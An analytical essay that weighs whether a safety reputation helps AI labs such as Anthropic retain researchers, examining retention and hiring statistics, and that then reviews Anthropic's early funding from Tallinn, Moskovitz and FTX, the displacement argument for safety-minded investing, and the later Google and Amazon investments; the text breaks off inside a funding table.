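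Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI himself, told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for everyone who resigned, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building human-level AI and not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. His account explains why people left OpenAI, but not why they chose another lab.

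### What the retention figures measure

The most quoted figure about Anthropic's staff is that 80% were still at the company at the end of their second year. It comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, which also reported rates of 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

SignalFire took the figures from LinkedIn profiles, where people often enter dates wrongly or late. It left out newer labs such as xAI and DeepSeek, which had not existed for the whole period. Meta's AI unit has no separate LinkedIn page, so the Meta figure covers the entire company and is weak evidence about its AI researchers. The rate also counts dismissals the same way as resignations.

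Anthropic's 80% retention rate is probably based on few people. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, it covers employees hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was very small. If there were 100 of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind could then easily be due to chance, although its 13-point lead over OpenAI would still be hard to explain that way. The near tie with DeepMind also shows that a lab can retain staff at about this rate without presenting itself as the industry's most cautious company.

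SignalFire has not published a comparable update. Its *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left the newer AI labs out of its analysis of how long engineers stay, because those labs lacked long-term data. SignalFire (2026) combined six labs into one group and gave no retention rate for any of them. Its main finding about the labs was that they had come to resemble large technology companies, with growing sales, finance and legal departments.

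The 2025 report also covered moves between labs. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. These ratios may reflect the labs' size and growth as well as engineers' preference for Anthropic, because a larger lab has more people to lose and a fast-growing lab has more jobs to offer.

Far more engineers can move from one lab to another than in the other direction, even if none of them prefers either lab. Suppose one lab has 2,000 engineers, another has 500, and a tenth of each leave every year, so 200 leave the large lab and 50 leave the small one. If the small lab has twice as many openings, a leaver from the large lab is twice as likely to join the small one as a leaver from the small lab is to join the large one. Eight engineers will then move to the small lab for every one who moves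 to the large lab. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for the labs' sizes. It acknowledges that some of the difference arises because Anthropic is "the hot new startup" and DeepMind has a larger, longer-serving team, but it calls the scale of the shift striking.

That report's explanations were autonomy, flexible working, career paths and Claude's popularity among developers. It did not mention safety. Two months later, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) gave Anthropic's mission as the main explanation. SignalFire wrote this second piece with Nick Lewis, who ran sales and marketing recruiting at Anthropic and had an obvious interest in the answer.

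The same article reported that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted, compared with 95% for sales and marketing. If concern about AI risk were the main reason for accepting, technical candidates might accept more often, though they also tend to have better offers elsewhere. Both rates exclude candidates Anthropic rejected at its culture interview, which tests commitment to the mission. Many of them might have turned the job down, so the interview could raise the acceptance rates.

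### Newer data on hiring and departures

Better data appeared in August 2026, when *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and non-technical staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

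The ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of loyalty because it rises with growth. If two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10, their researchers are equally likely to leave. But if one lab grows by 150% that year, it must hire 160 people, a ratio of 16 to one, while a lab that grows by 20% hires 30, a ratio of three to one.

Growth can be removed roughly. If a lab's headcount grows by a fraction *g* in a year and it hires *r* people for each one who leaves, then its departures, as a fraction of the staff it started with, are

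*d* = *g* / (*r* − 1)

Zeki put average annual growth in these jobs at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Combined with the 2025 ratios, those rates imply about 7 departures for every 100 staff employed at the start of the year at Anthropic, and about 21 at OpenAI. The calculation is crude, because it combines average growth over several years with ratios from one year. But it suggests that Anthropic lost a smaller share of its researchers, and that OpenAI's departure rate was closer to three times Anthropic's than the four times implied by the raw ratios.

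| Lab | Staff remaining after two years, from SignalFire | Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025, from OODA Loop | Researchers and engineers hired per departure, from Nolan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

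The middle column, also from SignalFire, is hard to reconcile with the rest. A lab that keeps 80% of its staff for two years loses roughly a tenth of them each year. If it hired only 2.68 people for each one it lost, it would grow by less than 20% a year, but Anthropic was growing much faster. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than any single number.

### Meta's offers

Meta's hiring in the summer of 2025 tested whether researchers would leave rival labs for more money. It was staffing a new unit called Superintelligence Labs, and OODA Loop describes Mark Zuckerberg often making personal offers to leading researchers at those labs. The title of Fortune's *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (2025) suggests how large the biggest offers were. Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's pay and said that Anthropic's people were staying.

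An employee who turns down such an offer gives up a known sum, so a refusal is more informative than a retention rate. But the labs have not published how many employees received offers, how large the offers were, or how many accepted. Amodei also had good reason to emphasize the refusals.

The refusals may also have made financial sense. Anthropic was worth about $170 billion at the time, and by late November 2026, after its listing, its market value was closer to $1 trillion. A researcher who left would have lost any shares that had not yet vested. Shares worth $17 million at the earlier valuation would be worth about $100 million at $1 trillion, before allowing for new shares the company had issued since. Nobody could have known that in 2025, but a researcher who expected even part of the rise had a financial reason to stay.

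### OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

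If safety affects where researchers work, the dismissals should make it harder for OpenAI to hire people who share these concerns. Zeki compiled its data in August, so it can't show whether they did. Hiring also takes months, and many people update their profiles late. Total hiring would also be a poor measure of the effect. If the dismissals put off 25 safety researchers, that could badly damage a safety team without noticeably changing the hiring figures of a company as large as OpenAI.

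The departures of 2024 are a more useful precedent because more time has passed. OpenAI lost several of its best-known safety people that year, yet in 2025 it hired 5.7 times as many researchers and engineers as it lost. In January 2026 it recruited Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the start-up's founding team (Fortune, 2026). So a lab can keep growing and attracting strong researchers after its safety reputation suffers, though OpenAI might have hired even more people if its reputation had been better.

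### Money, colleagues, compute and products

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan why their colleagues were leaving. They mentioned large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these reasons is about safety. Five people are a small sample, but DeepMind is one of Anthropic's main sources of experienced researchers, and almost as many people left it for Meta as for Anthropic.

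Some researchers also left DeepMind as their scientific freedom shrank, which looks like Stern's finding in reverse. DeepMind had become more focused on products and tightened its publishing rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind may now have to pay such people more to keep them, even if its reputation for safety hasn't changed.

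Compute is a less convincing explanation for the moves out of DeepMind, because DeepMind has access to Google's chips. Researchers do care about compute. Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Compute could still matter if a researcher expected a larger personal share of it at a smaller lab.

Colleagues probably matter a great deal to where researchers choose to work. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed. Within a day of Jumper's move, Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Nothing in the reports of these moves points to a disagreement about safety, and Adler and Pritzel may simply have wanted to keep working with Jumper.

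At Anthropic, however, the appeal of colleagues is difficult to separate from the appeal of safety. Dario Amodei told Fortune that everyone at the company trusts "that everyone else there is working for the right reason". Suppose a researcher joins because of AI risk, and a talented friend who doesn't care about AI risk follows. The friend can truthfully say that safety played no part in the decision, but the lab would not have hired either of them without its safety reputation.

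A safety reputation may also attract people indirectly, through products and shares. If the people who came for safety helped make Claude successful, the reputation indirectly drew some later recruits too. A study that subtracted the influence of colleagues, products and shares would therefore underestimate what the reputation contributed over time. But crediting the reputation with everything that followed would be equally wrong, since OpenAI also built popular products and valuable shares after many of its safety researchers had left.

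### Why retention cannot separate the motives

An employee stays when the whole job is worth more than the best alternative:

pay + expected gains on shares + colleagues, compute and interesting work + belief in the mission > best outside offer

A retention rate measures how many researchers stay, but not why. One might stay because they value the mission at $500,000 a year, and another because they expect to gain $500,000 a year on their shares. The two would behave differently only if the shares stopped rising or the lab abandoned its mission.

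The most direct way to isolate the mission's effect would be to repeat Stern's study with AI researchers and record which offer each person took. If candidates regularly chose Anthropic over similar jobs worth $300,000 a year more, that would be strong evidence that the mission attracts them, especially if they chose it less often after bad news about its safety. Such offers used to be hard to compare because shares in private companies were hard to value. Anthropic's shares have had a market price since November 2026, so comparing its offers with those of Google and Meta would now be much more reliable.

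Another approach would use events that suddenly change a lab's safety reputation, such as Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 or OpenAI's dismissals in October. It would compare departures among the lab's safety researchers and its other engineers, who hold the same company's shares and work with many of the same people. If annual departures rose from 10% to 22% among the safety researchers and from 10% to 13% among the engineers, the extra nine percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of the news. The obvious problem is small numbers, since nine percentage points on a team of 50 is four or five people.

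Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of AI, told Axios, in a *Scoop* on his equity (2026), that he left after four months, before any of his shares had vested. Employees have to stay six months for shares to vest. His case shows that concern about AI can outweigh a large financial reward, but it led him to leave the lab with the strongest safety reputation.

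### Hiring when the shares are valuable

When Anthropic was small and had no product, its uncertain financial prospects screened out applicants motivated mainly by money, much as low pay does. Valuable shares weaken that screening because they attract people who are not committed to safety, even though they don't deter researchers who are.

Suppose 100 committed researchers apply to a lab each year. If 100 other people also apply, half the applicants are committed. If the lab's shares become so valuable that 900 others apply, only a tenth are. The lab could still hire as many committed people as before, but it would have to identify them among 1,000 applicants instead of 200.

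Anthropic's leaders seem to recognize the problem. Axios' *Scoop* on Anthropic's interviews (2026) reported in August that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The rewards were large. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that the company advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, before any shares. Some candidates paid more than $4,000 for private coaching.

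One applicant told Axios that an interviewer in Anthropic's culture interview wanted to know how they would feel if safety concerns one day led the company to give up on AI, making its shares worthless. A former employee said the company suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which may be why other candidates remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. It is unclear when interviewers began asking this question. Two former employees said it had not been part of the process before, but posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, suggest that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held some form of culture interview since its first day.

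The question can reveal whether a candidate has thought about the conflict between safety and money, and an unprepared candidate may be surprisingly frank. But candidates give up nothing by saying they would accept the loss, so the answer isn't a costly signal. Coaching makes it even less informative. If 95% of the committed applicants in the 1,000-person example give a convincing answer and 40% of the others do, about 21% of those who pass will be committed, roughly twice the share among all applicants. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 80%, the figure drops to 12%, only slightly above the share among all applicants.

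It can also penalize honesty. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0", and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. That answer doesn't show that the candidate cared only about money, since someone who planned to give most of their shares to charity would also be unhappy, as would someone who believed the world was safer with Anthropic in business. As the applicant remembered it, the question was about how a person would feel, but the lab needs to know whether that person would support the decision or fight it.

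The question may be more useful as a warning than as a test. If applicants believe that Anthropic might sacrifice its share price, those who would mind most have a reason to go elsewhere, even if they could have given a perfect answer. But the warning is hard to believe while caution appears to cost the company so little. Axios pointed out that Anthropic's Claude app reached the top of the US download charts after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and that nobody outside the company could tell whether its best-known acts of restraint had reduced its revenue.

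The pay candidates give up to join a lab would be better evidence of their motives than their stated reasons. Anthropic doesn't negotiate its offers, according to a source who spoke to Axios, so a researcher who would have taken $200,000 less never has to reveal it. The company could find out by letting candidates choose between packages of different value, but a researcher who has already made a fortune at another lab can give up $200,000 without caring about safety.

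## The first investors: Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic was still small enough for a few sympathetic people to finance it. It raised $704 million in two rounds, mostly from people who said they were worried about AI. About $500 million of that came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliate, Alameda Research, both founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who is now in prison for fraud.

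### Two rounds, eleven months apart

Anthropic (2021) announced its first round, a Series A, a few months after the company was founded. Its Series B was nearly five times as large, and SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported it the same day it was announced.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 May 2021 | 29 April 2022 |
| Amount | $124 million | $580 million |
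| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Other named investors | Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Jaan Tallinn, Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, James McClave, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| Stated purpose | Research on large AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust | Infrastructure for studying and improving the safety of large models |

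Tallinn had funded work on AI risk for years, as had Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker that later became Polaris Ventures, joined both rounds, but Moskovitz is not on the Series B list. Ellison ran Alameda and Singh was a senior engineer at FTX, so three of the six named Series B investors worked together.

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and one of the first investors, backed the team more than the mission. He told Big Technology, in *The Making of Dario Amodei*, that an investor at such an early stage has "essentially no data" and must judge the people. He thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist and expected Anthropic to become "a very interesting research lab".

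Both announcements described more than a purely academic institute. In the first, Amodei said that Anthropic expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term" but also aimed to build more capable and reliable AI systems and then deploy them. Readers of that announcement could not have expected the company to avoid powerful models altogether, though Moskovitz believed it had a policy of not advancing the frontier.

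FTX's investment was much larger than any Anthropic had received before. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, cites a New York Times report that Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in late 2021 for 13.5% of the company. Anthropic didn't announce the Series B until several months later, so he may have committed the money well before then. The price implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion. FTX's $500 million was about 86% of the round and more than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023.

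Tallinn has pointed out that FTX did not invest in the first round and later bought non-voting shares. Amodei told Big Technology in July 2025 that Bankman-Fried's optimism about AI and interest in safety made him a good fit, but that Anthropic saw enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him only non-voting shares. Amodei was speaking long after Bankman-Fried's conviction, and hindsight may have made the red flags seem clearer, but the terms are consistent with his account.

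### Earlier attempts to influence a lab with money

Tallinn had previously been an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which began in 2010, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat and hoped to steer it toward human safety. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which ended any influence his shares had given him.

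Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Holden Karnofsky co-founded and Moskovitz largely funded, made a grant instead of buying shares. In 2017 it promised OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation expected the partnership to do more good than the money, because it would give Open Philanthropy some influence over how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. During those years OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and started selling access to its language model GPT-3.

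It's hard to say how much either funder achieved. OpenAI might have commercialized even faster without Karnofsky on the board, and he may not have opposed what it did. But both cases show how quickly a funder can lose this kind of influence when a larger company buys the lab or the lab finds a partner with far more money.

Tallinn also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and regularly met Amodei and others there, but he never put money in. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately.

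### The displacement argument

Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his philosophy had been "to displace money that doesn't care". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

- A promising AI lab will raise the money it needs, whoever provides it.
- When an investor who cares about safety buys a stake, an investor who doesn't care about safety is left with a smaller one.
- Owners who care about safety will make the lab more careful, or at least won't push it to be less careful.

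If all three are true, a safety-motivated investor can make a lab safer without speeding it up. That would answer an obvious objection to investing in a technology the investor thinks may be catastrophic.

How far the argument works depends on how much of the new money replaces other money. If an investor puts in *I* dollars and a fraction *d* of it replaces money that others would have provided, then

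extra money for the lab = (1 − *d*) × *I*

and the rest, *d* × *I*, changes only who owns the lab. If 90% of the $124 million in Anthropic's Series A replaced other money, the investors gave the company about $12 million more than it would have had. If only 20% did, they gave it about $99 million more.

Critics who think Tallinn sped up AI and admirers who credit him for the safety research that Anthropic did with his money both have to believe that *d* was low. If *d* was high, he deserves neither the blame nor the credit, and the only remaining question is whether it mattered who owned the shares.

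Investors displaced by safety-motivated ones can put their money elsewhere. A venture capital firm that loses its chance to put $100 million into Anthropic may invest it in a less careful lab, which would increase total investment in AI, or in a company that has nothing to do with AI. The safety-motivated investors, meanwhile, could have spent their own money on safety research right away. Tallinn's policy has been to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, which at best postpones that spending.

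The premise about influence seems the weakest. Tallinn wanted someone on Anthropic's board who would represent his worries, but he didn't take a seat himself. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was among the first to warn about advanced AI. Muehlhauser joined the board but had only one vote among several, and he left in 2024.

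FTX had no vote, so if Bankman-Fried made Anthropic more careful, he did so either by persuasion or by leaving its managers alone.

### Tallinn's own verdict

Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that "Plan A failed." The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign. Jack Clark said Anthropic had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between people's private concern and their public reluctance to act on it.

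Tallinn called Anthropic "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen" and gave it credit for holding back Claude. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anybody else, should be building such systems, and he now wanted governments to limit the compute that developers could use to train a new model. When he invested, he had liked the idea of a lab that focused on safety, but he had also thought that starting another lab was "proliferation" and might speed up the competition.

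An unsigned letter is a rather harsh test of an investor's influence. Few minority shareholders in any industry could persuade a company to suspend its main activity for six months while its competitors decided whether to do the same. But the third premise matters most in cases like this, when caution would set the lab back. If caring owners can influence a lab only when caution is easy, they don't add much to what the founders would have done anyway.

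In a 2025 online discussion, Tallinn disagreed with a critic's suggestion that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without him and Moskovitz. He thought Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded it from the start. He believed the founders took money from sympathetic people because they didn't want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

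If Tallinn is right in these comments, the Series A investors barely sped Anthropic up, but they also paid for little safety research that would not have happened anyway. He also has a reason to believe this. Critics often ask him why he invests in something he fears, and he has a good defence against the charge that he made it arrive sooner if other investors would have taken his place.

### Whether other investors would have paid

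Anjney Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, remembers the first fundraising differently. He introduced the founders to 22 venture capitalists, and 21 refused to invest. The Twenty Minute VC, a podcast that interviewed him, uses the 21 refusals to advertise the episode. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It* adds that most of the investors asked what GPT-3 was, and that Anthropic hoped to raise $500 million but settled for about $100 million.

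Podcast Digest's summary isn't fully reliable. It lists Bankman-Fried and Amazon among those who rescued the first round, but Bankman-Fried invested in the second and Amazon later still. Midha also has a reason to overstate the number of refusals, since he looks better if more people were wrong. But the podcast's own page also gives the number, and so many refusals are hard to reconcile with Tallinn's view that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money.

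The refusals are inconclusive because Anthropic needed only a few investors to say yes. Even if twenty-one firms refused, a twenty-second could still provide $100 million. The founders might have found an investor more easily if they had offered ordinary terms and promised a product sooner. Amodei told Big Technology he pitched Anthropic as having the talent to build the best models at a tenth of the usual cost, which could have appealed to someone with no interest in safety.

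Tallinn compares Anthropic with other companies founded by people who left OpenAI, several of which relied on venture capital from the start. Some of them are poor comparisons for Anthropic's fundraising in 2021. Thinking Machines, for example, raised money after investors had seen from ChatGPT how large the market could be. In 2021, a fund manager who had never heard of GPT-3 could reasonably have turned Anthropic down.

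The evidence from 2023 is mixed. That May, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round that valued Anthropic at $5 billion. So a conventional investor was willing to invest on FTX's scale about a year after the Series B. But according to FindTube, Razavi had to write two long memos to persuade her partners, and she called the investment "a big leap of faith", even though ChatGPT had already made language models famous.

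Anthropic could probably have replaced the $124 million, though it might have taken longer or raised somewhat less. A few rich individuals or one bold firm could have provided that much, and Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3.

FTX's $500 million would have been much harder to replace. If Podcast Digest has the original target right, Anthropic had already tried to raise about that much and failed. Without FTX, the two rounds would have brought in about $204 million. That might well have kept 40 people working until investment surged after ChatGPT, but Anthropic would probably have had to train smaller models or run fewer experiments in the meantime. FTX's money therefore brought some of Anthropic's work forward by perhaps a year, though this is only a guess because Anthropic has not published its 2022 spending.

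The displacement argument therefore fits the two rounds badly. Tallinn gained some influence by investing, but Anthropic could probably have raised the money elsewhere, so his investment made little difference to how much the company could do. FTX's money probably let Anthropic do much more, but FTX got no votes. Anyone defending the FTX investment on safety grounds has to argue that it was good for Anthropic to grow faster, which the displacement argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

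### Terms, control and recruiting

If the money was replaceable, the early investors could still have changed the terms on which Anthropic got it.

One such term is the price. At a valuation of $3.7 billion, $500 million bought about 13.5% of Anthropic. At half that valuation it would have bought 27%, leaving the founders and staff with less. Spark invested a year later at a valuation only about a third higher, despite ChatGPT's success in between, which suggests that FTX paid generously. But start-up valuations generally fell during 2022, which may partly explain the small increase. Tallinn's remark about a better valuation implies that sympathetic investors in the Series A may instead have paid less than venture capitalists would have.

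Control probably mattered more. A venture capital firm that provides most of a round normally expects a board seat, but FTX provided most of the Series B and got neither a seat nor a vote. Daniela Amodei said at the time that Anthropic was working on its governance, and the founders could do that work without a large investor able to block them.

Friendly investors might have made it easier for Anthropic to hold Claude back in the second half of 2022. The company's main outside investors were Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and FTX, and none of them had an obvious reason to demand a quick release. A conventional fund with a board seat might have objected. However, nobody has reported that the investors discussed the decision, and the founders might have delayed Claude regardless of who owned the shares.

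The third possible effect is on recruiting. Tallinn said it was plausible that being able to point to investors who shared its concerns helped Anthropic hire its first staff, but he wasn't sure. He and Moskovitz were well known in the AI safety community as donors. A researcher wondering whether Anthropic was serious could reasonably take some comfort from knowing that Tallinn had looked at the company and invested. If even a handful of good researchers joined for that reason, the investors' reputations may have helped Anthropic more than their money did.

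The first investors' names could also mislead people. An applicant may assume that a famous investor has checked the company's safety plans, when the investor mainly trusted the founders. Other investors may then invest because the applicant joined, so that each person's confidence depends on someone else's.

### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency and for his writing on decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He explained in 2025 that he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety, or to take part in something he believed increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

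His main reason doesn't depend on additionality, because even an investor who replaced every dollar he withheld couldn't have supplied his approval. If an investor's approval helps a lab recruit, withholding it should make recruiting slightly harder. But a refusal has this effect only if people hear about it, and it is much easier to find out who invested in a lab than who declined.

Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a serious concern. It had made him hesitate too, and he had discussed it around then with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But when he imagined a world in which he had declined, it didn't seem obviously better. He acknowledged that the difference might not have shown up yet.

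They also disagreed about whether a person should decide as an individual or as one of a group. If six investors each offer $25 million to a lab that needs $100 million, any one of them can truthfully say that the lab would raise enough without them. But this isn't true of them as a group. If three of them refuse for the same reason, the lab has only $75 million.

Tallinn conceded that critics had a fair point here if one accepts functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Wei Dai didn't want that support and relied instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He said he was very confused about how to apply theories like functional decision theory in practice, and he suspected that people's reasons differ too much for one person's choice to stand in for many others'.

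Anthropic had a small circle of early investors, so it matters whether it could have replaced them as a group. Tallinn alone may have been easy to replace, but it is much less clear that Anthropic could have replaced Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and FTX all at once, particularly if the researchers it wanted to hire had learned that they had refused to invest.

Wei Dai's worry about bias is reasonable, but Tallinn is a partial counterexample. Two years after leading Anthropic's first round, he told a reporter that his plan had failed and that governments should restrict the company's main activity. Investors with less money, or with closer friends at the lab, might find it harder to say such things.

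### What happened to FTX's shares

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange turned out to be missing about $8 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He must also forfeit $11 billion, according to Dellinger's *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity* (2026). An appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2026, and YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026) reports that in September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

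The administrators of FTX's bankruptcy took over its Anthropic shares and sold them because they had risen in value. If the shares had been worth less than FTX paid, the administrators might have argued that an insolvent company had overpaid and tried to get cash back from Anthropic.

In March 2024 they arranged to sell most of the stake for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* lists the largest buyers from court documents:

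- ATIC Third International Investment Company, which has ties to Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the Abu Dhabi government, agreed to buy 16 million shares for nearly $500 million.
- Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, agreed to pay nearly $100 million.
- Funds run by the asset manager Fidelity agreed to pay over $44 million for nearly 1.5 million shares.

The administrators sold the rest later that year. Grigera Naón reports that Jane Street alone spent $1.34 billion, but all the buyers together paid roughly that much across the 2024 sales. The total was about 2.7 times what FTX had invested and about a sixth of the missing $8 billion, and it went toward repaying FTX's customers. Anthropic got nothing from the sales, because the shares passed from one investor to another.

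The buyers of FTX's Anthropic shares did far better than FTX's customers. Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, bought $50 million of the shares in 2024 and valued them at about $3 billion after Anthropic's listing, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. If FTX's whole stake had risen by the same proportion, it would be worth about $80 billion. The headline of Grigera Naón's article puts the windfall much lower, at $35 billion. Either amount would cover FTX's original shortfall several times over.

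Bankman-Fried has criticized the administrators for selling. But their job was to repay customers, who in 2024 had already waited more than a year for their money, and the large holding was in a private company that might have failed. Keeping it would have meant betting what was left of the customers' money on AI, which is close to what Bankman-Fried had done.

The sale also shows that, even without fraud, the displacement argument has a weakness, because a safety-motivated investor's shares can pass to people with other motives. An investor who said he cared about AI risk owned more than a tenth of Anthropic, and within three years his stake belonged largely to a trading firm, a fund with ties to a foreign government, and other financial investors. The Ford Foundation, a charity, also bought some. The new owners didn't gain a say in how Anthropic was run because FTX's shares carried no votes,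 but a safety-motivated investor with voting shares would have to think about who might own them next.

### What the fraud implied about Anthropic

Nothing in the accounts of the investment suggests that Anthropic knew about the fraud. Many professional investors, who had more experience checking companies' finances, also trusted Bankman-Fried. His crime also does not show that Anthropic's concern about AI was insincere or that its models were any less safe, since he committed the fraud at FTX and had no vote at Anthropic.

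According to Grigera Naón, mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Amodei soon after Amodei left OpenAI. The two moved in the same circles and shared a fear of powerful AI. People in such a community can easily mistake a shared concern for evidence of good character. Anthropic was cautious enough to limit Bankman-Fried's power, but it still accepted his money. Amodei's statement that Bankman-Fried's conduct proved far worse than he had imagined is believable, but by his own account Amodei already had doubts when he accepted the investment.

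Because of the fraud, people who had never chosen to invest in an AI lab also carried part of the risk. Bankman-Fried was illegally using customers' money for many other bets at the time, so his customers stood to lose if the Anthropic investment failed, whether or not those particular dollars were theirs. By luck, the shares rose and helped repay them.

Bankman-Fried's interest in AI safety may well have been sincere. In a November 2026 interview, when he no longer had shares to promote, he still put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 25%. A person can sincerely fear AI and still steal from customers, so a lab that chooses investors for their views on AI risk has to check their honesty separately.

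## Google, Amazon and the public markets

After FTX, Anthropic raised most of its money from companies that sell computing and from ordinary financial investors. Google and Amazon became its two largest outside shareholders. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that together they owned 28% of the company by its stock market listing in November 2026. None of their shares carried votes. Both had plenty of commercial reasons to invest, and little in their statements, the prices they paid or the terms they sought suggests that they accepted a lower return because Anthropic was careful.

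### The deals in order

Google invested in Anthropic before Amazon did. According to *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, Google and Anthropic signed their first letter about Google's rights in October 2022, weeks before FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Observatorio Global UDLAP, citing CNBC, puts Google's first investment at $300 million for about 10% of Anthropic. That implies a valuation of about $3 billion, less than the $3.7 billion at which FTX had invested a year earlier.

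Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, finished paying it in March 2024 and added another $4 billion that November. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, lists the investments reported by January 2025 as $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic, and $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI.

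The sums grew quickly after that. Anthropic (2026) announced the final figures for the listing and the round before it, and Amazon announced its April 2026 investment. The April valuations come from Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) and *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

| Date | Investor or round | Amount | Valuation of Anthropic |
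|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2022 | Google | $300 million at first | About $3 billion |
| May 2023 | Round led by Spark Capital | $450 million | $5 billion |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | Not announced |
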